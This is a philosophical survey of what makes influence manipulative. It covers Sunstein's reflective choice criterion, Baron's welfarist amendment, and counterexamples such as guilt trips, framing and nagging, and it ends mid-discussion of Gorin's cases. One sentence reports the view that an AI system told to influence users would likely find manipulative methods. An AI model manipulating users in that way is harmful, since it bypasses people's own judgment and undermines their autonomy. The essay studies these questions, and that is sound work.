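# What makes influence manipulative, and what is wrong with it: reflective choice, autonomy, dignity and welfare

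## Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

In moral philosophy, manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or act as someone else wants. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion and regard it as at least suspect, but they disagree about what distinguishes it from other influence and why it is wrong when it is wrong. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) dates the first recorded English use of the word for psychological control of other people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning only to the 1970s.

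The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), by the philosopher Robert Noggle, gives an everyday example. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead, but his reasons have not persuaded her and he will not use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her until she gives in. The entry lists ten such tactics, including gaslighting, where Irving makes Tonya doubt her judgment so that she will rely on his, and emotional blackmail, where he lets her see that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, though the details matter. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

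For a long time philosophers discussed such tactics mainly in medical ethics. Most medical ethicists hold that a patient has not validly consented to an operation if her doctor manipulated her into it, but they agree much less about which ways of talking to her are manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The surgeon has to choose one version, and it is not obvious whether she manipulates the patient by choosing the one that favors the treatment she thinks best. The same question came up earlier and more prominently in debates about advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", but the philosopher Robert Arrington replied that it very seldom manipulates its audience.

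According to Cohen, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on nudges prompted the recent interest in manipulation. A nudge is a deliberate change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing options or changing incentives much, as when a cafeteria manager puts the salad at eye level. Some nudges only inform people. The ones that attract most of the suspicion rely on fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1, and make little use of System 2, the slow and effortful kind. Lately much of the worry has moved online. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it more than plausible that an AI system instructed to influence its users will find ways of doing so that we would otherwise count as manipulation.

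### Four ways to influence someone

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein names three ways to compromise people's freedom: forbidding them to do things, defrauding them and manipulating them. The law has long dealt with force and fraud but has rarely addressed manipulation as such, which is one reason Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, took up the subject.

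In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and persuasion by imagining two people who want money from the same woman, Valerie. A robber tells her to hand it over or die. A charity worker points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. The robber coerces her and the charity worker tries to persuade her, but neither manipulates her.

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving her reasons and evidence to weigh. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, adds that the persuader must present the facts and reasons in a sufficiently fair and neutral way. A passenger who warns a driver that he is about to crash changes what the driver does, but nobody would call the warning manipulative.

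Coercion is influencing someone by force, or by a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative. The phrase about alternatives comes from the philosopher Allen Wood, whose account Harrison (2015) summarizes in *Manipulation*, a review of the collection where Wood published it. Wood considers manipulation subtler because it makes the alternatives less attractive but leaves them in place. Irving's threat to sulk fits this description, since Tonya can still do Y and put up with the sulking. But it is unclear how unattractive an alternative must become before it stops being acceptable. A lonely person might find losing her one friend about as hard to accept as a robbery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's separate entry on coercion excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation, without explaining why.

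Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. It overlaps heavily with manipulation, but Todd rejects the idea that the two are the same. He borrows a case from Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. A man stands at a fork in the road and sends travelers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk. Todd expects the travelers to feel duped when they find out, but not manipulated. He suspects this is because the trick takes no special knowledge of their situation or psychology, only the knowledge that people generally believe directions.

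The claim that some deception is not manipulative is open to dispute, since some accounts treat all deception as a kind of manipulation. The claim that some manipulation is not deceptive seems firmer to me because it rests on more than one example. People can use true statements to manipulate others in several ways.

Cohen cites research in which people asked to jump the queue at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". The request worked just as well as one with a real reason, though the reason it gave was true but empty. A child can also nag for ice cream without saying anything false or hiding anything.

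### Whether everything in between is manipulation

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion makes the category far too broad. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him and not expecting her to reflect on his choice of cologne first. Cohen gives the example of a customer who smiles at a clerk in the hope of better service. Neither the man nor the customer gives reasons or makes threats, and few people would accuse either of manipulation. Anyone who accepts the definition and also holds that manipulation is always wrong must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody, which hardly anyone believes.

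Placing persuasion at one end of a line and coercion at the other also leaves no clear place for lies. If the line measures pressure, a plain lie exerts none, so it would sit next to honest argument. Cohen instead treats persuasion, coercion and deception as three fixed points and asks how manipulation relates to each.

Even that scheme is hard to apply when the manipulator works on a person's circumstances rather than her mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells another of Rudinow's cases. A man asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. He tells her that he will climb the water tower and make a scene that forces the clinic to take him. Half an hour later the police, who believe they have talked him down, bring him back and suggest a night's observation. The clinic admits him. He has tricked the police, but the officer knows his plan and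 gives in because she has no viable alternative. Noggle calls what happens to the police psychological manipulation and what happens to the officer situational manipulation. The second looks much like coercion by Wood's test, and some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on a person's state of mind.

Philosophers writing about free will also use "manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of someone's mind by neuroscientists, gods or brainwashers, which is a separate subject.

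### Testing a definition by cases

The arguments above all use what Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the method of cases. A philosopher proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for an influence to count as manipulation. Others then look for cases, real or invented, where the definition conflicts with considered judgment. A definition can be too broad, counting influences that are not manipulation, too narrow, missing some that are, or both. "Manipulation is influence by deception" is too broad if Todd is right about the road to Minsk, and too narrow because of the nagging child. Sunstein's proposal, that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, can be tested in the same way.

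It is less clear how much a counterexample proves. Counterexamples rely on intuitions. Jongepier and Klenk point out that these may vary with time and place, and that the published ones come largely from philosophers in rich Western societies. Surveys could widen the sample, but it is uncertain how much evidence lay people's answers provide about what manipulation is, particularly if the concept turns out to be technical.

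It may also be impossible to define manipulation. Todd raises the possibility that it is a "family resemblance" concept, whose cases resemble each other in various ways without any one feature being common to all of them. Cohen expects some vagueness in any account of a social phenomenon, so he does not treat an isolated counterexample as a refutation. That seems reasonable, though getting a clear and common case wrong, rather than a borderline one, should still count heavily against a definition.

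A feature common to all manipulative acts might explain what is wrong with all of them. Jongepier and Klenk observe that if there is no such feature, no single moral reason can count against every case. Sulking to get one's way may then need to be judged differently from comforting a friend.

### Three questions, and a definition that runs them together

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) answers seven commentaries on his earlier essay and asks his critics to separate three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified. Noggle's encyclopedia entry calls the first the identification question and groups the other two under the evaluation question. People can agree that Irving manipulates Tonya when he makes her feel guilty, but disagree about whether he wrongs her or had a good enough reason.

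Few philosophers take the shortcut of defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. Philosophers call such a definition moralized. The term is also used in work on coercion, where *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* applies it to accounts on which coercion requires a prior normative judgment. Wood has given the best-known argument against defining manipulation this way.

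Wood argues that moral argument should identify facts about a situation that give us good reason to condemn or approve, not merely invoke our sentiments or unargued intuitions. "He manipulated her" can report such a fact only if we can establish it before we reach a moral verdict. The moralized definition rules this out, because we would have to find out whether Irving wronged Tonya before we could tell whether he manipulated her. "He wronged her because he manipulated her" would then mean only "he wronged her because he influenced her wrongly". Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point about social media. If someone asks what is morally problematic about it, "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer, but it would be much less informative if "manipulative" already meant "morally bad".

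Wood also gives an example in which the word "manipulation" carries no blame. A politician at a rally silences a heckler by skillful manipulation instead of calling security, and we might well applaud. A defender of the moralized definition has to say either that the politician did wrong or that he did not manipulate the heckler, and neither sounds natural. Wood had argued similarly in *Exploitation* (1995) that exploitation is not unjust or wrong by definition, and then looked for the belief that makes us regard it as typically wrong.

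The argument is strongest against defining manipulation simply as "wrongful influence". A definition in terms of deception, for example, names a feature that we have independent grounds to dislike, so it can help to explain manipulation's bad reputation without assuming it. This partly answers the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that an adequate account has to explain that reputation. A neutral definition also leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong, though anyone who claims that it is would have to argue for it.

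### The terms of the moral debate

Most objections to manipulation appeal to one of three values: autonomy, dignity or welfare. Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own values and judgment, and Irving may threaten it when he gets Tonya to act on his judgment instead of hers. Dignity is a person's standing as someone owed respect, whom others may not treat as foolish or use as a tool. Welfare is how well people's lives go, and welfarism is the view that acts and rules should be judged by it. A welfarist therefore asks whether Tonya ends up better or worse off. These values can overlap. Sunstein allows that dignity might be a component of welfare or a wholly independent value, but insists that nobody will understand manipulation without it.

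Philosophers also distinguish two ways in which an act can be wrong without being wrong absolutely. A pro tanto wrong is wrong to some extent, but other considerations may outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise to drive an injured stranger to the hospital does the right thing on balance, but the promise was still a reason against doing it. A prima facie wrong is only presumed wrong, and the presumption can fail so completely that nothing wrong remains, as perhaps it does for a feint in football. If Irving's manipulation is pro tanto wrong but justified, he still has a moral reason to prefer an honest method that would work equally well, which he lacks if the presumption against manipulation has failed completely. Not all writers use the terms this way. Todd, for example, calls manipulation "prima facie wrong" to mean that it needs an excuse or a justification, which is closer to what others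 mean by pro tanto.

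## The reflective choice criterion

Sunstein is mainly interested in influence without lies or threats. In one of his examples, a father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote town in Nebraska. The father brings up the years he spent raising the child, complains that they were not always fun, and adds that he may not have long to live. All of this may be true, and the child can still stay at home, but many people would call the appeal manipulative.

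Sunstein's explanation is the reflective choice criterion. In the 2016 version, he writes that a statement or action can count as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The father relies on guilt to bring about the visit, without asking whether the child has time to come or what the visit would mean to either of them. The criterion applies only to intentional attempts to influence choices. Taking a friend to lunch to cheer her up makes no appeal to her judgment either, but it is not manipulation unless the aim is to get her to decide something.

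People who discover how someone influenced them tend to complain that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, even if they were told nothing false and could have refused at any time. The criterion matches this complaint. Sunstein says a justified sense of betrayal afterward is often a sign of manipulation, which he regards as similar to deceit but milder. By this criterion, warnings, bill reminders and calorie labels are normally innocent even when they change what people do, because they give people something to reason with. The criterion also lets us identify manipulation before we decide whether it is wrong. Police officers who trick a would-be kidnapper manipulate him by bypassing his deliberation, but they may well be right to do it.

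### Three earlier accounts

The idea that manipulation damages the process of choosing is older than Sunstein's essay. He quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a manipulator, unlike someone who coerces, leaves his victim's options as they are but "perverts" the way she makes up her mind, comes to prefer things or takes up goals. Sunstein notes that "perverts" needs defining, and he takes it to mean using methods that do not appeal to, or produce, the right degree or kind of deliberation.

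Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, gave a more specific definition in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation. They defined psychological manipulation as intentionally and successfully influencing someone by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. This suits medicine, where a patient has to understand an operation before she can consent to it. But the definition is broad enough that a surgeon who deliberately speaks in a calm voice could count as manipulating a patient, since the voice may reassure her without adding to her understanding.

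In the third account, from a 2013article on nudging and manipulation, T. M. Wilkinson describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities and treats people as "tools and fools". Bypassing means producing a choice without involving the person's reasoning, as involuntary hypnosis would. Subverting seems to mean that the person still reasons but is led to reason badly. In one of Sunstein's examples, which might be a case of subversion, a credit card company advertises a very low introductory rate, surrounded by happy and elegant cardholders, to sell a card that is expensive once the rate expires. Customers may compare the introductory rate carefully with other rates and still give too little thought to what comes after.

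Sunstein considers the ideas of subverting and insulting someone's judgment too vague to use as they stand, at least where nobody has lied. He makes them concrete by asking whether an influence engaged enough reflection. Though he does not emphasize it, his definition also covers attempts that fail, whereas the definitions he quotes from Faden and Beauchamp and from Wilkinson require the influence to succeed. By his definition, the father's appeal is manipulative even if the child never goes to Nebraska.

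### How much reflection is enough

Without the word "sufficiently" in the definition, any influence would be manipulative to the extent that it did not appeal to reflection. Sunstein rejects this as far too broad. A friend might describe an option in its most attractive light and in a cheerful voice, a transportation department might run a graphic campaign against texting while driving, or a politician might defend same-sex marriage by movingly describing how same-sex couples live. It is debatable whether these appeal to anyone's capacity for reflection, but Sunstein argues that even if they do not, they are not necessarily manipulative.

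"Sufficiently" suggests that the influencer has in some sense fooled people, or at least has not adequately engaged their deliberation. This helps little, because "adequately" only repeats "sufficiently", and if fooling people is the real test, the amount of reflection may not be what matters. Sunstein defends the openness of the word, arguing that we cannot tell whether someone has manipulated people without asking about their capacity to deliberate on the particular question. He regards a sign warning of deer on a remote road as clearly innocent; it gives a driver very little to think about, but she needs no more than that. He treats a vivid presentation of the advantages of one mortgage as borderline. The amount of reflection required therefore seems to depend on the decision, though he gives no rule for working it out.

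Sunstein also prefers to treat manipulation as a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising tries to avoid deliberation altogether, while many other influences only sway it. In the television series *Mad Men*, the advertising man Don Draper sells Kodak a campaign for its new slide projector by showing pictures of his own once-happy family and calling the machine a carousel that takes people back to childhood. Sunstein counts this as manipulation, but as a modest and fairly benign form. These degrees are compatible with the threshold that the word "sufficiently" suggests if we think of manipulation as a shortfall. An influence that engages enough reflection is not manipulative, and one that engages too little is more manipulative the further it falls short.

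The standard is objective, since it depends on whether the influencer in fact engaged the person's deliberation sufficiently, whatever that person believes. A customer can be manipulated by a salesman without ever noticing, and she is mistaken if she feels manipulated by a fair summary of the facts. This is why Sunstein speaks of a *justified* sense of betrayal. Even so, whether an influence is manipulative can differ from one person to another. The same advertising campaign may work on some viewers almost entirely through their automatic reactions but prompt others to deliberate, and Sunstein would say that it manipulates only the first group.

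He describes what goes wrong using psychologists' distinction between System 1 and System 2. System 1 leads a person to eat the brownie, while System 2 lets them consider whether eating it is a good idea all things considered. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to keep System 2 out of the decision or badly informed. He treats the two systems as a useful simplification, although he thinks they may also correspond to different regions of the brain. The criterion doesn't depend on whether they do, and it doesn't require a low opinion of emotions. Someone who thinks emotions are themselves judgments of value can still agree that a manipulator plays on them without encouraging much thought about the values at stake.

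An appeal to System 1 cannot be enough to make an influence manipulative, since countless choices depend partly on things that nobody reflects on. Whether an influence is manipulative therefore depends on how much of the decision it leaves to System 2, which Sunstein assesses in several cases.

### The criterion applied to cases

Sunstein calls subliminal advertising manipulative without qualification, because it affects people without appealing to their conscious awareness, so their deliberation plays no part in the result. He also considers a cinema chain that announces that its previews contain subliminal advertisements. The audience would know about the influence but still could not weigh it, and he thinks they could fairly object. On his view, secrecy is common in manipulation but does not define it.

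Sunstein's next case uses only true statements. Officials tell people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they do X. For this population, that means an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein expects the word "triple" to alarm many people who would shrug at an increase of 2 in 100,000. Any description of a risk has to frame it somehow, and he does not consider framing manipulative in itself. But officials who choose this frame because it frightens people are probably aiming at System 1 and showing little respect for System 2. He concludes that the message can count as manipulative, at least in a mild sense.

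Sunstein adds that the message may be justified if it saves enough lives. Officials and citizens can see the same risk differently. For one person, the extra risk is 0.002 percentage points, and she might reasonably decide that X is not worth the trouble. Across 100 million people, it amounts to 2,000 deaths. One could also describe the case as deception if the officials intend people to conclude that the risk is large, since they would be using a true sentence to produce a false belief. We can object to the message under Sunstein's criterion without establishing what anyone came to believe.

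Sunstein's third case concerns loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. A government that wants people to save energy might tell them how much they lose by not insulating their homes, instead of how much they would gain by insulating them. He thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulation, because people remain fully capable of assessing the overall effects. After a new regulation from the Federal Reserve Board, some banks wanted customers to opt in to costly overdraft programs, and their letters used phrases such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection" and "STAY PROTECTED". But here he thinks it is reasonable to claim that the letters manipulated customers, to their detriment.

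It is hard to get both verdicts from the definition. Sunstein mentions that the banks were acting in their own interest and the customers ended up worse off, but on his own account those facts bear on whether manipulation is wrong, not on whether it has occurred. He also mentions the evident effort to cause alarm, but the energy campaign may be trying to cause some alarm too. A better explanation may be that the letters made the decision harder to think about. "Protection" is a misleading name for an expensive service, and a customer who believes she is about to lose protection is less likely to ask what it costs. The energy campaign, by contrast, states the loss as a sum of money, which people can easily restate as a gain.

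The fourth case is telling people what others do or think. Officials who know the research on social influence can truthfully say that most people in a community pay their taxes on time, which psychologists call a descriptive norm, or that most people think everyone ought to pay on time, which is an injunctive norm. Descriptive norms usually have more effect, but citing them backfires when most people are behaving badly, so officials may then do better to report what people approve of. Sunstein finds it a strain to accuse a truthful official of manipulation, because what other people do and think can be part of the evidence that a reflective person considers. He allows, though, that picking whichever version works best might seem manipulative.

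This verdict depends partly on psychology. If such messages worked by triggering conformity before people had thought about them, we would have more reason to call them manipulative, and Sunstein says only that this is far from clear. He might also need to distinguish between the two kinds of norm. If an official knows that most people pay late, and for that reason reports that most people disapprove of late payment, she leaves out a fact that many readers would want. Her message is then similar to the one about heart disease.

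Default rules are the last of these cases. A default applies to people who make no choice, and people tend to stay with it. Sunstein imagines officials who use this tendency to get printers to use both sides of the paper, put households on green energy or enroll workers in retirement plans. He says people may stay with the default because they take it as a suggestion from whoever designed the plan, in which case it gives them information to consider. Or they may stay out of inertia, in which case the official is exploiting System 1.

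Sunstein concludes that even defaults that work through inertia are not manipulative, so long as the official hides and suppresses nothing. Some default has to apply, and one that leaves workers out of a retirement plan until they join will stick for the same reasons as one that enrolls them. People also reject defaults they really dislike when opting out is easy, and he cites a study of thermostat settings among employees of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The need for some default supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because some description of a risk is also unavoidable, and he still objects to officials who choose the most frightening one. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on openness and easy opt-out, and it would not hold for a default that takes three forms and a phone call to escape. In his 2025 book, Sunstein holds that most nudges are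 not manipulative but that some are.

The criterion also covers much familiar behavior. Sunstein includes some of what lawyers do in front of juries, what doctors do when they want patients to choose a particular treatment, and what people do in romance. He also includes an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. As he describes it, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer themselves, and the same was true of positive posts. This experiment may not belong on his list, because the researchers set out to change people's moods, and he does not count changing a friend's mood over lunch as manipulation unless it is a way of influencing her choices.

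### From engagement to respect

Sunstein (2025) uses a different wording in *Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject. He defines manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He doubts that any single definition could cover everything, and he gives a second, quite different account later in the book.

Under the new wording, what matters is how the influencer treats the person's capacity to reflect, rather than how much reflection the influence engages. This removes "sufficiently" and some of the problems it caused. The friend with the cheerful voice may not prompt much thought, but she shows no disrespect for anyone's judgment. The change also helps with influence that prompts plenty of thought. In the same chapter, Sunstein describes how the philosopher John Rawls, while serving in the Second World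 War, heard a Lutheran pastor preach to the troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese ones. Rawls was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false. Sunstein agrees that the pastor treated the soldiers with contempt, though he presents the case as a lie and not specifically as manipulation. The sermon would have been just as disrespectful however long the soldiers reflected on it.

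That example also shows a drawback of the change. Sunstein thinks the new wording helps to distinguish manipulation from coercion and deception, but liars do not respect people's capacity for reflective choice either. The older wording seems to handle coercion better. The robber who tells Valerie to hand over her money or die gives her every reason to deliberate about her options, so by that standard he engages her reflection and does not manipulate her. It is much harder to maintain that he respects her capacity to choose, so the new definition probably needs a further condition to exclude him.

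Respect is also a moral notion, unlike engagement. Sunstein still insists on defining manipulation before judging it, and he maintains that a doctor who manipulates a patient for the sake of her health may be acting well. But he acknowledges that his preferred definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. Whether this builds too much moral judgment into them depends on how we read "does not respect". The phrase could mean treating someone's judgment as an obstacle to get around, which we can establish without a moral verdict, or it could mean withholding respect that we owe her.

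The difference matters in the kidnapper case. In the earlier essay, Sunstein held that the police manipulate the kidnapper and that wrongdoers like him have forfeited their right to respectful treatment. If manipulation means withholding respect that one owes, the police do not manipulate the kidnapper, because they owe him none. Sunstein can keep his original verdict only if getting around the kidnapper's judgment is enough to count as manipulation.

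In his 2026 interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein put the idea more narrowly, calling manipulation "a form of trickery" that fails to treat people with respect as capable of making reflective choices. He illustrated it by saying that he had worked on his book for 15 years, that he had two children and two dogs, and that he did not know how he would cope if people disliked the book. This is a clear guilt trip, but it is doubtful as an example of trickery because a listener can see exactly what he is doing. In the book's preface, he writes more cautiously that manipulation is often, but not always, a kind of trickery.

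### Good and bad reflection

Both of Sunstein's versions refer to reflection without saying what kind. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) argues that this is a mistake, because some reflection only strengthens a person's existing preference. A voter who likes a candidate may spend an evening thinking of more reasons to like him and be no closer to a good decision.

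Baron therefore proposes changing Sunstein's definition to distinguish more clearly between good and bad manipulation, and to distinguish good reflection from bad. Good reflection serves the decision maker's own goals and is actively open-minded, meaning that the person looks for alternatives and for evidence against the option they favor, then weighs them fairly. On his account, manipulation is bad because manipulators aim to prevent either such reflection or the choice it would lead to. The proposal fits the rest of his work, in which he judges moral rules by a utilitarian standard and blames much of what goes wrong in the world, especially in government, on deficient thinking.

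The amendment would barely change Sunstein's verdict on subliminal advertising, though it might change the reason for it. A subliminal advertiser may not be trying to stop people from reflecting, since the message is supposed to work whether they reflect or not. But if they would have decided against the product after thinking it through, he is trying to prevent that decision.

In the heart disease case, Baron's test would probably lead to a firmer verdict than "mild" manipulation, which was Sunstein's. An open-minded reader would ask what number was tripling, and the officials chose their wording because most readers will not ask. If knowing the answer would have led many of those readers to decide against X, the message also prevents that choice. Baron had published a paper on the confusion of relative and absolute risk in 1997, long before the debate with Sunstein.

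The amendment is most useful for the overdraft letters. Sunstein could distinguish the banks from the energy campaign only by appealing to the banks' selfishness and the harm to customers. Baron can ask what each customer would have chosen after looking at the fees and the alternatives. Many would presumably have declined the service, and the banks worded their letters to prevent that. But most people who insulate their homes after reading about their losses might well have done so after careful thought. By the same test, truthful statements about other people would be harmless when readers treat them as evidence, but suspect when officials use them to keep readers from examining a question they would otherwise examine.

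Under Baron's amendment, whether a default is manipulative would depend partly on what each person would choose after reflection. A worker who wants to save for retirement, and would enroll if she thought about it, loses nothing when her employer enrolls her automatically. But suppose a city enrolls households in expensive green energy by default, and counts on one that would refuse after a few minutes' thought never to think about it. For Sunstein, the city's plan is not manipulative if the city hides nothing and makes it easy to leave. Under Baron's amendment, the plan would still be manipulative toward that household, even though its neighbors are glad of the same default.

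The drawback of Baron's question is that we have to know, or guess, what people would choose if they reflected well. Sunstein's original question, how much reflection an influence engaged, is vague, but observers can often answer it by looking at the influence itself. Answering Baron's requires a view about the chooser's goals and what better thinking would lead her to choose, and the people most confident of having such a view are often those who want to influence her.

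## Counterexamples to the reflective choice criterion

Most of the counterexamples that bear on Sunstein's criterion began as objections to other definitions of manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason or works by non-rational means. Sunstein's criterion includes the qualifier "sufficiently", which those definitions lack, so a case that refutes them may not refute his.

### Charm, clothes and appetite

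The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives an example similar to Sunstein's cheerful friend in a workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Someone gets a date by asking in a cute, flirtatious manner. Flirting works on mental processes other than understanding, so Faden and Beauchamp's definition counts it as manipulation. Barnhill thinks it need not be, though one could add details that would make it so. Sunstein can agree with her. A person who says yes to a date knows roughly what she is agreeing to and has little to weigh, so she can still reflect as much as the decision requires despite the charm. The same is true of the friend's cheerfulness, unless she is praising an option that needs more thought, such as a mortgage. This is a good reply, but it relies on a judgment about how much thought a date deserves, which his definition does not supply.

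Job candidates also dress up for interviews to make a good impression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that clothes worn on a single occasion give little if any rational basis for conclusions about what someone is like day to day. Still, it would be odd to call dressing up manipulation. One reply is that interviewers know candidates do it and can discount it. Some of the effect presumably survives, or people would stop bothering, but the interviewer still has a résumé and an hour of answers to think about, which may well be enough reflection to satisfy the criterion. One could instead accept that the candidate manipulates the interviewer and add that some manipulation is harmless. As the encyclopedia observes, we would then need to know what distinguishes the harmless kind from the rest.

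Appeals to the Golden Rule are harder to reconcile with the reflective choice criterion. Suppose a boy takes another child's toy, and his parent asks how he would feel if someone did that to him. The question may influence him more through the imagined feeling than through any fact, but few people would accuse the parent of manipulation. Defenders of the criterion can reply that imagining the other child's position is a way of reflecting, because the boy learns or remembers what his action does to someone else. That seems right, but if they count this feeling as part of reflection, they have to say which other feelings count.

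Sunstein credits Barnhill with raising a further difficulty, which is that some judgments are properly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to a food or a person. In one of her cases, a bakery puts each fresh batch of cookies in an open window, knowing that the smell will draw people in. In another, a homeowner bakes cookies before an open house, knowing that the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill considers only the homeowner manipulative, because the smell of cookies is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but a poor one for buying a house. Sunstein's criterion is consistent with both judgments if we accept that buying a cookie calls for hardly any deliberation.

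The same allowance also implies that if a judgment calls for no reflection, no influence on it can be manipulative, because any influence engages enough reflection. In a footnote to his 2015 essay, Sunstein concedes that changing someone's attraction through associations or vivid pictures, without argument, might be manipulation that his definition fails to cover. Suppose a woman dislikes her brother's new girlfriend and keeps mentioning her together with things that disgust him, until the attraction fades. Sunstein could answer that the attraction is not a choice, but staying with the girlfriend is, and that choice deserves thought. This answer works less well for a waiter who puts a customer off the fish with a slimy comparison because the kitchen wants to sell the chicken. Nobody needs to deliberate about lunch, but the waiter still seems to be manipulating the customer, if only slightly.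 So although Barnhill's point first looks like a defense of the criterion against the charge that it is too broad, it is mainly a reason to think the criterion is too narrow.

### Pressure that people notice

Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are among the most familiar kinds of manipulation, and they are hard to miss. In another of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a vacation in Brazil, but her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. Over a weekend together, he repeatedly tells her that she is going to a dangerous, outlaw country and that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels very guilty and cancels the trip. Barnhill stresses that Janice may be clearly aware of what her father is doing and how. People often know that someone is manipulating them into guilt, pity or embarrassment even as they feel and act on it.

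This refutes the view that manipulation is always hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version of that view, in which manipulators influence people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Others say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intention plain.

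Sunstein's criterion fares better, because noticing an influence is different from reflecting on the choice. Janice could notice that guilt was influencing her without her own judgment making any difference, like the cinema audience that knows about the subliminal advertisements. In that version, the criterion correctly counts her father as a manipulator.

But suppose Janice thinks hard about it. She compares her parents' fear with the pleasure of the trip, decides that their fear is a good reason not to go, and cancels. Mike has now engaged her capacity for reflective choice and given her something to reflect on, yet few people would say that he has stopped manipulating her. The parent of the nagging teenager may likewise decide that buying a phone is better than another month of nagging, and a girl whose friends want her to smoke may weigh a cigarette against their scorn. They deliberate,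 and they may even reach the right answer. For the same reason, Sunstein's earlier wording does not count the robber as a manipulator. That is not a problem, because we can call the robber's influence coercion, but we have no such alternative name for what the teenager does.

The best reply to the nagging counterexample is that nagging wears people out. The encyclopedia mentions Michael Cholbi's observation that ego depletion, the weakening of self-control through use, might lead people to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. A parent who gives in at the fortieth request may no longer be reflecting well. But this reply does not cover a parent who gives in at the first request because they foresee the next thirty-nine.

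Barnhill also describes a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. During the discussion, the partner who wants to go calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent agrees rather than disappoint them. That parent's reasoning is unimpaired, because once the children have cheered, going may really be the better choice. Barnhill calls this manipulating a situation, contrasts it with manipulating a person, and admits that she has no single account of both. Sunstein could also restrict his definition to the manipulation of persons, but this would be a bigger problem for him than for Barnhill. Nagging and peer pressure often work by changing the situation too, so his definition would miss clear and common cases.

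### Gorin's cases

A manipulator can also give people only good reasons. Gorin (2014) argues this in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, against the view that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. By these he means the capacities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust both to new information, and act on one's conclusions. He considers several interpretations of "bypass or subvert" and looks for manipulation that each one misses.

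His counterexample to the view that manipulation must bypass reasoning is Jones, a presidential candidate who needs the support of religious conservatives. Jones regularly invokes Scripture when he argues for his platform, though he is very skeptical about both God and Scripture. Voters infer that Jones is like them and vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, but he has not bypassed their reasoning, because he depends on their ability to draw that inference.

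One way to subvert someone's reasoning is to put her into a state of mind in which it cannot function properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before pushing a bill that will tighten their grip on power. Gorin describes a doctor who influences a patient's choice without doing this. Ms. Jackson is ninety and probably has no more than six months to live. She demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor, Dr. Rasmussin, considers the treatment futile and wants to keep it for patients who would benefit more. He has no intention of providing it, but he does not want to hurt her by saying so. Instead of telling her that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 percent do not, and she "refuses" it. He exploits a bias that she already had rather than creating a fear or compulsion that disables her judgment.

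Gorin can still call this subversion if subverting people's reasoning means preventing it from doing its job, and its job is to help them achieve their own ends. Ms. Jackson wants every chance of better health and a longer life, and the framing leads her to choose against that. Gorin then describes a man whose reasoning does this job. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he is motivated to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, looks for the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him, intending that Jacques will accept them and end his life. Jacques reflects for some time, accepts the arguments and ends his life. James exploits no bias, and the decision follows from beliefs and values that Jacques already held.

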